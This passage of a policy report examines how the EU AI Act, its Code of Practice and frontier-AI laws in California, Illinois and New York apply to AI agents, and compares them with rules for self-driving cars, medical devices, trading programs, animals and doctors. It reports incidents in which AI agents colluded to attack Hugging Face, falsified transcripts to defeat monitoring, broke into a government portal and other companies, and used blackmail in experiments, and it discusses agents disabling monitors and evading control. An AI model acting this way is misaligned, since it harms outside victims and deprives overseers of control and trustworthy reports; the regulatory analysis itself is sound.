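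One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies published the first standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

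The standards that matter most for the hiring assistant, including those on risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, are among the missing ones. Nannini and colleagues stress that the standards depend on one another, so a provider gains little from following just one. They reported in April that the standards body had more than 400 requests to reconsider the risk management draft alone. That standard is supposed to take account of how autonomous and adaptive a system is, but it is unclear whether it will include details such as how often to test for drift. The Future Society, the think tank where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, has predicted that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents.

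For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. A developer would therefore be the first to judge whether its own agent's drift is traceable enough. Market surveillance authorities can check afterwards and impose penalties.

### Three positions

| | European Commission | Nannini and colleagues | Gardhouse and Oueslati |
|---|---|---|---|
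| Does the Act apply to agents? | Yes, under the existing definitions | Yes, and so do several other EU laws | Yes in principle, but it falls short in practice |
| Can high-risk agents comply? | No specific answer so far | Not if their drift is untraceable | Some oversight duties may be technically infeasible |
| What should happen next? | Keep watching developments and consider new strategies if necessary | Providers should list everything the agent can do and whom it affects | Standards should address agents explicitly, and the EU's AI Office should issue guidance |

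All three agree that the Act covers agents. The European Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary", so it has not rejected either of the other positions. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The May draft made a little progress by adding a few lines on combined systems.

Much of the disagreement between the two groups of researchers is about emphasis. Both think some agents will have trouble meeting the duties on oversight and consistency. Nannini and colleagues write for providers, so they treat this as a reason to change the agent or keep it off the market. Gardhouse and Oueslati write for policymakers and treat it as a gap in the rules. *Regulating AI Agents*, their longer paper with Kolt, extends the criticism to the institutions that have to apply the Act. If an agent cannot comply because nobody can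 trace its behaviour, one could equally say the law is working, since it keeps a system off the market that its provider doesn't understand.

They do differ on what the law requires about misuse. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that only model providers must address the risk that people will misuse agents, while agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements. Nannini and colleagues say that Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. The text of Article 9 supports them, because it applies this requirement to every high-risk system. Gardhouse and Oueslati are more accurate about agents outside the high-risk class, such as most coding agents and the third developer's office assistant.

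## Do the rules for general-purpose and frontier models fill the gap?

An AI office assistant can rank job applicants without being high-risk under the EU AI Act, as long as its documentation clearly rules out recruitment. But the language model inside it may come under a second set of rules, in Articles 51 to 55, which apply regardless of the model's intended use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that are also based on a model's abilities.

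The EU's strictest model rules cover general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Roughly, a systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market or on society, and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model, and it confirms that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

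### The Code of Practice

Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

Signatories to the Code must always consider four risks. A model could help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, enable large cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale. The fourth risk is loss of control, which the Code defines as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require anyone to have misused the model. Possible sources of loss of control include deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to changes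 in its goals.

The Code distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its 14 listed capabilities include operating autonomously, planning far ahead, using tools, recognising a test and evading human oversight. Its ten propensities include "colluding" with other AI systems, "harmful resistance to goal modification" and "lawlessness". Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have, so an assessor can call a model lawless without deciding whether a model can have legal duties.

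These lists came out a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, and the attack fits both "colluding" and "lawlessness" fairly well. The Code also counts AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, so signatories have to protect their systems from their own models.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can browse the web and run software. To assess loss of control, the developer first writes scenarios, such as the model disabling a monitor during a long task. It then looks at past incidents, tests the model, traces how the behaviour could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Some of the tests must be open-ended, because these might reveal unexpected behaviour. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". If the developer decides the risk is unacceptable, it adds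 safeguards and starts again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must repeat this process until every risk is acceptable.

Signatories must complete this full assessment before releasing a model, and run lighter tests at set points throughout its life. After release, they must reassess the model if there is good reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds, for example because its propensities have changed, it has gained new tools, or it has been involved in a near miss.

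The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the EU's AI Office. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities or the model gets around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not develop, release or use the model until it has dealt with the problem.

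However, the European Commission's Code requires developers to define the tiers by capability, while including propensity is optional. This makes some sense, because a model that can't break into anything is harmless in that respect, whatever it tends to do. But when two models can both break in, capability doesn't show which is more likely to do so. GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so tiers based only on capability would rank Astra as more dangerous. Yet in OpenAI's decoy test, only Sol attacked the forbidden system.

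### Three American statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

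The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might engage in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might be "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

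The clause about unsupervised conduct directly describes harm that a system initiates. It compares the model's conduct with a human crime, so a regulator does not have to find a person who intended the harm. The comparison could still be awkward in court, because theft depends partly on the thief's intent, and it is unclear how a judge would apply that requirement to a model.

These definitions don't prohibit anything by themselves. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework must cover models that get around oversight during internal use. Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" and cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".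 The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it need not have hurt anyone.

Every other category of incident requires actual harm. Late amendments added this requirement to some of the categories and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 does not order developers to stop, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that continued training past a certain threshold would therefore break the law only if it had promised in its framework to halt there.

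The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses nearly the same definitions and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Under the statute, the auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has met its legal duties and how good its internal controls are. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit differently, as an examination of model risks and mitigations. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result.

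According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, Illinois can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, is similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law largely tracks those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard. But they differ on how quickly developers must report incidents, and Crowell & Moring found an audit requirement only in the Illinois law.

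### Harm before anything is sold

Product law usually doesn't need to apply until a manufacturer wants to sell a product. A pump in the manufacturer's laboratory, for example, can't give a patient the wrong dose. But the AI incidents of 2026 harmed outsiders even though they happened during training, evaluation and internal use.

The European Commission's Code covers a model's development and the developer's own use of it, as well as its release. Signatories must track and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. But the full assessment is due only before release, and the AI Office normally receives the report on it when the model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office knows much less about the model than the developer does.

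The Act also has an exception that the Code can't remove. Under recital 97, the duties on model providers don't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might rely on this exception for an unreleased research model, but that would be hard to justify once the model had broken into somebody's computer and read their data, because this would affect that person's rights.

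California and Illinois define catastrophic risk to include risks from development, storage and internal use. In both states, large developers must send the authorities summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. New York's law may well be similar, but the general description of the three laws as harmonised doesn't show how far New York's law covers internal use.

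| | Does it cover internal use? | Who must hear about an incident? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, subject to the Act's exception for purely internal processes | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
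| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |

Both states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has the same 72-hour deadline as Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

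These deadlines would have made a difference only if the incidents qualified as reportable. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August. Counting from that date, a developer would have had until 15 August to report it under the Illinois rule, 17 August under the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches, and 27 August under California's rule. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September.

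But the breach was probably not a critical safety incident in either state. It injured nobody, it caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and there is no sign in the public accounts that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Code's category fits better, although a regulator would have to decide whether the breach was serious enough and whether the Code covers harm in Australia.

Every deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident. The agent had entered the portal on 18 June, so up to eight weeks may have passed before any deadline began to run. Even a prompt report would have gone to a regulator rather than the victim. Neither the Code nor the reporting rules in California and Illinois require the developer to tell the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

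The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition of a critical safety incident slightly better. Some of the agents falsified parts of their transcripts, which could count as deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. The exercise was meant to test hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the falsified passages did not demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

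Anthropic's models attacked real companies but are not known to have tried to deceive Anthropic. The agent in AISI's tests deceived an outsider rather than its developer. So California's law would probably not have required a report on most of the 2026 incidents. This is a serious weakness, because the law's stated aims include alerting public authorities to emerging risks.

The Code has a lower threshold. Its five-day rule explicitly covers cyberattacks and applies even if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the breach. Signatories must also consider near misses, which could give warning before anyone gets hurt.

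OpenAI had such a warning in May, when staff noticed some of the unauthorised messages its agents had sent. If its routine tests had picked up the same behaviour, and somebody had recognised what the messages meant, the Code would have given a signatory reason to look more closely at whether its models tended to collude.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

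The power to recall a model is of little use if the developer has never released it. For a model in training, the Commission would probably have to rely on its power to require providers to comply with their duties, and recital 97 could be important in any dispute.

Two months is too short to judge these powers by their results. As part of its preparation for agents, the European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate agents' safety and security.

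The AI Office will need that sort of expertise. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the chapter. They pointed out that Britain's AISI had recruited leading technical experts by paying well and hiring quickly, even though it has no regulation to enforce.

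Gardhouse and colleagues also see a problem in how enforcement is divided between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities. Both may have reason to investigate the same incident, and working out who is responsible could delay action.

### Do developers still have to foresee the harm?

Faroldi argues that the rules on general-purpose models have the same fault as the rules on products. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and providers still have to identify and list harms, mostly before release. He also doubts the Code's safeguards, arguing that filtering a model's outputs can't prevent loss of control because control is lost when the agent gets around such measures. A monitor may also miss manipulation if each step looks innocent.

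The American statutes are open to the first criticism because they define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. The Code is less open to it because it names loss of control as an outcome, which a developer can watch for without predicting every way it might come about. The Code's lists of capabilities and propensities are also explicitly non-exhaustive.

Faroldi leaves out some of the most relevant safeguards. The European Commission's Code also suggests making a model's reasoning easier to inspect and protecting other safeguards from the model's attempts to subvert them. These are only examples, and the developer decides which measures are appropriate.

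One argument for these rules is that duties triggered by behaviour don't depend on the system having an intended purpose. If an agent disables its monitor, the developer can detect and report this whether it sold the agent for bookkeeping or for office work in general. The same applies if an agent breaks into a government website while researching public spending.

This defence is convincing for monitoring and incident reports, but less so for the decision to release a model, which the developer must make before seeing how the model behaves in ordinary use.

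## How does the law regulate other things that act for themselves?

Regulators can't know in advance exactly how a self-driving car or a newly qualified doctor will behave, because both will meet situations that their testing or training didn't cover. The law permits both anyway, subject to conditions. Some of these conditions depend on a stated purpose, as the EU AI Act's do, but others would work for something whose purpose nobody could state.

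### Automated vehicles

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has the transport secretary decide whether a vehicle passes a "self-driving test". The designers must intend a feature of the vehicle to drive it with nobody controlling or monitoring it, and the vehicle must be able to drive that way safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

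A self-driving vehicle is authorised only for stated locations and circumstances, which engineers call its operational design domain. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the type of road, speed limit, weather, light and surrounding traffic among these limits. For example, a car authorised only for dry motorways in daylight may not drive itself in snow.

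Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do this. The transport secretary can suspend the authorisation if the vehicle "has committed a traffic infraction", or on suspicion of one during an inquiry. Nobody has to show that the company intended or foresaw the infraction, so it could not keep its authorisation by showing that its manual required the car to obey red lights. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the developer of an office assistant may avoid the high-risk duties because its documents exclude recruitment.

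The standard of safety is that of "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published in June, sets out ten draft principles for applying it. They describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and keeping safe margins. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results. If, hypothetically, careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, then by the rule of three a company's cars would need to drive 30 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse.

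People in the government's workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe how such a driver behaves. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Britain has also proposed that manufacturers explain how they interpret the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

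The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 use the same human benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and record safety data. The draft that Sidley examined set no numerical thresholds. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while the British government had expected early 2027. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

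These rules cover how the car drives, but choosing a destination and planning a route fall outside the regulated driving task, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. The car has a lot of solution autonomy in traffic but no goal autonomy.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the best-known safety record. The British consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. It also cites a study of insurance claims, using Waymo's data, that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

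But the same cars kept driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal in every American state. Austin's school district counted 20 incidents between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars' software to avoid holding up buses, according to the company's explanation, quoted by CarComplaints in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. A car would yield to a school bus and conclude that it might be in the way. Waymo says the car then "reasoned that it should proceed". This is a small example of a system choosing a bad way to achieve a goal that people gave it. No part had broken, and the sensors that detect pedestrians were working throughout, according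 to the company.

Waymo updated the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. In November 2026, the US regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus safety violations came after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop running while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. Under the British Act, the transport secretary could vary an authorisation to exclude those hours without taking the cars off the road for the rest of the day. Albeu (2026), an Albanian news site, reports that California imposed a similar limit, barring Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered stretches closed for roadworks.

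The British scheme has no comparable record. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run driverless pilots with the consent of local transport authorities (Department for Transport, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). Uber and Wayve started London's first robotaxi service on 3 September without a permit. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that each car carries a licensed driver who stays legally responsible, and that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

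Reed and colleagues think the testing of self-driving vehicles is too specific to driving to support general conclusions. That is fair about the test itself, because driving has a published code of conduct and millions of competent humans to compare the machine with, and "general office work" has neither. But requiring a stated domain and a body that answers for the machine's conduct doesn't depend on anything specific to roads.

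### Medical devices

American device law, like the AI Act, starts from a product's purpose, but gives the manufacturer less control over how that purpose is determined. FDA looks for the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the labelling, and can infer it from the product's design and how the firm sells it, as well as from what the firm says. A company that sold a "wellness assistant" with a built-in insulin calculator would struggle to persuade FDA that it wasn't a medical device.

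A medical device's intended use does not change merely because the firm knows that doctors use it for something else. Doctors may generally use a lawful device for an unapproved purpose if they judge it right for the patient. The law relies on the doctor's licence for uses that the device's approval does not cover. This does not work if the device picks the new use itself, because no doctor has made that judgment.

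Software can get approval to act without a doctor if its task is narrow enough. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No clinician has to interpret the image. If the photograph is good enough, the program either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in a year. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without. An assessor can examine both kinds of mistake, missed disease and unnecessary referrals, but nobody could examine every kind of mistake that might be made by an agent that books appointments, changes prescriptions and writes to insurers.

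In 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan for devices that change after approval. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes could affect the device's benefits and risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. An eye-screening company might plan to retrain its program for a second camera and release the new version only if it still catches 85 per cent of cases in 1,000 fresh photographs. Screening for a different disease would need a new submission.

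The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider planned in advance, but a recruitment agent's provider would assess its own plan, whereas the FDA can reject a vague one. Both arrangements require time between a change and its release for somebody to run the test. If an agent changes its behaviour by adding a note to its own memory, there is no such gap unless the provider creates one, for instance by holding new notes back until the software has checked them.

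In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Oscar Freyer, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argue that US and European medical device rules were made for narrow, static products and now obstruct agents that could run whole clinical workflows. They suggest that regulators hold off enforcing some requirements in the short term, and later offer voluntary approval routes that depend more on evidence from actual use. In the longer term, regulators could treat an agent more like a trainee doctor, who earns autonomy by performing well under supervision.

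The trainee model suits a broad task much better than a list of intended uses does. Holding off enforcement is harder to defend, because regulators would be relaxing the rules when they had the least evidence about how agents behave on a ward.

### Machines in a fixed space

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must design the control system so that the machine stays within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. An outside body must assess any self-evolving component that uses machine learning and performs a safety function.

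Under these rules, a warehouse robot can learn any route between the shelves, as long as its learning can never take it through the door to the loading bay. The manufacturer doesn't need to predict the route, because a wall or a cut-off switch limits the harm whatever the robot has learned. But the manufacturer must still assess hazards from the way it intends the robot's behaviour to evolve.

Nobody knows yet how well the new rules will work, but factories have kept robots behind fences for decades. Larry Layne, an occupational safety researcher, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78 per cent of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Confining a robot therefore protects workers only if they also stay outside the fence.

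Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, think machinery rules suit "Confined Actors", which are systems whose effects have clear limits, such as industrial robot arms and diagnostic programs. They doubt that product rules can work for systems that keep adapting, because these rules rest on the assumption that the manufacturer controls the product.

For a software agent, the equivalent of a robot arm's movement space is the set of accounts, files and networks it can reach. These limits can be as firm as a physical fence, but they are much easier to get wrong, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike a robot arm, a software agent can also study the limits placed on it.

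### Trading programs

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has regulated algorithmic trading since January 2018. It applies to firms whose programs decide details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A firm must test its program away from the live market, introduce it under preset limits, and monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. The law doesn't require the firm to predict every trade.

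Another control requires a program to shut down if it executes the same strategy too many times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar limit would suit an AI agent that keeps trying to get past a barrier.

In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital showed what can happen without such controls. Its staff had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and old software began sending erroneous orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

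The controls worked better at Citigroup in London in May 2022, under rules that Britain had kept from MiFID II. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Hard limits blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader clicked past a pop-up warning and the other $189 billion went to a trading program. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million. The hard limits and the cancellation prevented most of the damage, but the warning failed, much as dose alerts fail when nurses stop reading them.

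Stop functions work well in trading because every order passes through a gateway and unfilled orders can be withdrawn. Even then, Citigroup could not reverse the $1.4 billion of sales that had already gone through. An agent that sends emails, edits databases and signs up for services acts through many channels, and few of its actions wait in a queue where somebody can cancel them.

Each firm's controls also cover only its own program. The pricing agents that kept prices high in the experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer would have passed any check for faulty orders. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models could settle on the same strategy without communicating, and move a market faster than human traders do when they follow one another. They report that a British parliamentary committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial system by the end of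 2026.

### Dangerous animals

British law regulates the keeping of tigers, even though a tiger has no intended purpose. Under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, a private keeper needs a licence from the local council, which requires secure accommodation and insurance. If the tiger injures somebody, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper strictly liable, meaning liable however careful he was, with a few exceptions, such as when the injury was entirely the victim's own fault.

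The law classifies animals by species. A species is dangerous if people in Britain do not commonly keep it as a domestic animal and fully grown members are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. For other animals, the keeper is strictly liable only under narrower conditions, including that the keeper knew about the trait that made the animal dangerous.

Horses belong to the second group. One night in 1996, something that was never identified frightened three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through the fencing and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and seriously injured the driver, Hossein Mirvahedy. The courts found no negligence by the keepers, but in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) the House of Lords held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses are known to bolt when terrified.

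That result is useful for thinking about AI agents because a court could decide who paid without finding out why the animals acted as they did. But it came seven years after the crash. Strict liability may persuade the next keeper to build a better fence, but it doesn't provide for checking the fence beforehand, which is what the licence is for.

Both laws depend on knowing the species. Tigers behave much as they did in 1976, so a council does not need to test each one. Copies of an AI model also share traits, so a court could treat a model version as a sort of species. But developers release new versions every few months, and the traits can differ a lot between them, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer might replace a version before it had a reputation.

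### Modified organisms

A genetically modified plant can spread and reproduce on its own. EU law therefore requires consent before anyone releases such a plant, based on a separate risk assessment for each case. Work usually begins in a laboratory or greenhouse under containment rules. If the results are good, the developer can move to a small field trial and later apply to sell the plant. Consent to sell lasts ten years at most, and the developer must monitor the plant and report new risks.

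An American case shows how this can fail. In Oregon in 2003, the company Scotts grew a field of creeping bentgrass modified to survive a common weedkiller. Lidia Watrud and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency found that its pollen had fertilised other grasses up to 21 kilometres away. Scotts later agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, but this did not undo the spread.

Staged release works if each stage is informative about the next and the developer can still stop when the results are bad. The bentgrass trial produced information too late to contain the plant. A small release of an AI agent can be easier to reverse, because the developer can usually switch the agent off. But it may be less informative, because some models, unlike plants, behave differently when they are being observed. A small release can also miss failures that appear only when thousands of copies run at once.

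### Doctors and other professionals

A doctor's work is too varied for anyone to list in advance, so the law mostly regulates the person. Medical schools and examiners vet her, more experienced doctors supervise her, and courts judge her conduct by what a responsible body of doctors would accept. In Britain she spends her first year with provisional registration, which limits her to approved training posts. Later she has to show every five years that she is still fit to practise, and a tribunal can end her career for serious misconduct.

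Discipline works partly because some doctors cause far more trouble than others, so retraining or removing a few could prevent a lot of harm. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2013) examined nearly 19,000 complaints against Australian doctors and found that 3 per cent of the country's doctors accounted for 49 per cent of the complaints.

There may be no bad 3 per cent of AI agents to remove. Suspending the copy that leaked a patient's records would leave 10,000 others with the same tendency, so a regulator would have to suspend the model version. That would be more effective than striking off one doctor but also far more disruptive, like suspending every cardiologist in the country at once.

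Supervision can miss a person who hides what he is doing. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, had killed 215 of his patients and may have killed more. A court had convicted him of drug offences in 1976, but the medical regulator let him keep practising with a warning. Other doctors countersigned the cremation forms. Such doctors are extremely rare, so regulators can trust most of the profession, but they have much less basis for trusting a new AI model.

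Professionals also respond to the threat of punishment because they can lose their income, reputation and liberty. An agent has none of these to lose. It may still respond to a threat, but not in the way a regulator would hope, as the blackmail experiments by Lynch and colleagues showed. The sanction therefore has to fall on people or companies, who can retrain or withdraw the agent.

Reed and colleagues explain that British financial regulation already makes senior managers personally responsible for the outcomes their firms must achieve, though a 2026 review for the regulator saw a possible gap when an AI system makes the decisions. Data protection authorities have been stricter. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection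 regulator rejected this argument because the tax authority had chosen to use the system.

Reed and colleagues doubt that firms can simply treat agents as staff. An agent may confuse correlation with cause or tolerate risks that its user would not. Its explanation for a decision may also not be the real reason. A senior doctor learns a lot from asking a junior doctor why she chose a drug, but someone supervising an agent needs independent evidence, such as a log of its actions.

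### Comparing them with AI agents

| | Breadth of task | Freedom over goals | Response to sanctions | Speed and number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | Driving in stated conditions | None; a person chooses the destination | Only the company responds | Traffic speed; thousands share one program |
| AI medical device | Usually one diagnosis or treatment | None | Only the manufacturer responds | Fast; often many copies |
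| Self-evolving machine | A few physical tasks | None; it can learn new methods | Only the manufacturer or operator responds | Limited by its moving parts; often many copies |
| Trading program | Placing and cancelling orders | None; the firm sets the strategy | Only the firm responds | Thousands of orders a second; rivals may run similar programs |
| Dangerous animal | Whatever its body allows | Has drives of its own | Can learn from punishment, but cannot understand a law | Slow; breeds slowly |
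| Modified organism | Growth and reproduction | Has no goals in the usual sense | None | Slow, but copies itself |
| Professional | Broad within a field | Wide, within duties to clients and the public | Usually strong | Human speed; one of each |
| Narrow AI agent | One line of work, with many possible means | Little by design; it can set sub-goals | Unreliable; the company responds | Very fast; thousands of copies |
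| General AI agent | Almost anything a computer can do | Little by design; it can set sub-goals and drift | Unreliable; the company responds | Very fast; thousands of copies |

AI systems that choose their own actions are the only entry in the table to combine a professional's range of action with a trading program's speed. The law allows doctors a wide range of action because they are separate people who work slowly and have something to lose. It lets trading programs act fast because they can only place orders.

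Most of the rules for machines would work fairly well for a narrow agent, such as the one that handles complaints. Its provider can define its domain as certain customers, databases and payments, and enforce that domain outside the language model. Hard limits can cap each refund and the daily total, so that splitting a refund into smaller payments gains nothing. The provider can test planned changes against a fixed set of old complaints. There is also a human benchmark, because companies already know what a competent complaints handler does.

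The analogy with machines is weakest on the means an agent might use. An agent might get around a restriction by opening an account in somebody else's name, which a car can't do. The limits on an agent therefore have to cover what its credentials allow it to do, including actions unrelated to complaints.

The operating domain, the change plan and the human benchmark lose most of their value for a general agent, because each requires someone to define its task. Staged release still makes sense, starting with few customers and few permissions. It also makes sense to have a named company that a regulator can sanction for what the agent does, whatever the company's documents say. Logs, limits on repeated attempts and the power to suspend a whole model version don't depend on the task either.

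Confinement is more awkward, because a general assistant with no access to email, files or the web is of little use to an office, whereas a zoo can still display a tiger in a secure enclosure. Strict liability for the keeper would let the assistant keep that access, but it raises the question of who counts as the keeper when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it.

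Hospitals offer a partial model for regulating agents that can do many kinds of work. A fully qualified surgeon still needs a hospital's permission to perform particular operations there. A company could likewise approve a general agent for one job at a time, with separate permissions, limits and standards for each, which would turn it into several narrow agents. This would cover a lot of ordinary office work, as long as the agent answering complaints could not use the payroll agent's password.

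## Who is liable for harm that no person chose?

An AI agent cannot pay compensation, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person. Anyone it harms has to find a human or a company to sue. For most accidents, courts make people pay only if they were at fault, which depends on what they knew and what they could have foreseen or controlled. It would be unfair to blame a driver for a crash she could not have foreseen or prevented. It would also be fairly pointless, since the threat of a lawsuit can't make her more careful about a danger she doesn't know about.

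If a manager tells an AI agent to delete a rival's files, a court can hold her liable because she knew what she was asking for. But if she tells it to tidy a shared folder and it breaks into the rival's network while doing so, no person decided to break in. The court then has to decide whether someone should have prevented the break-in, or should pay for the harm even without being at fault.

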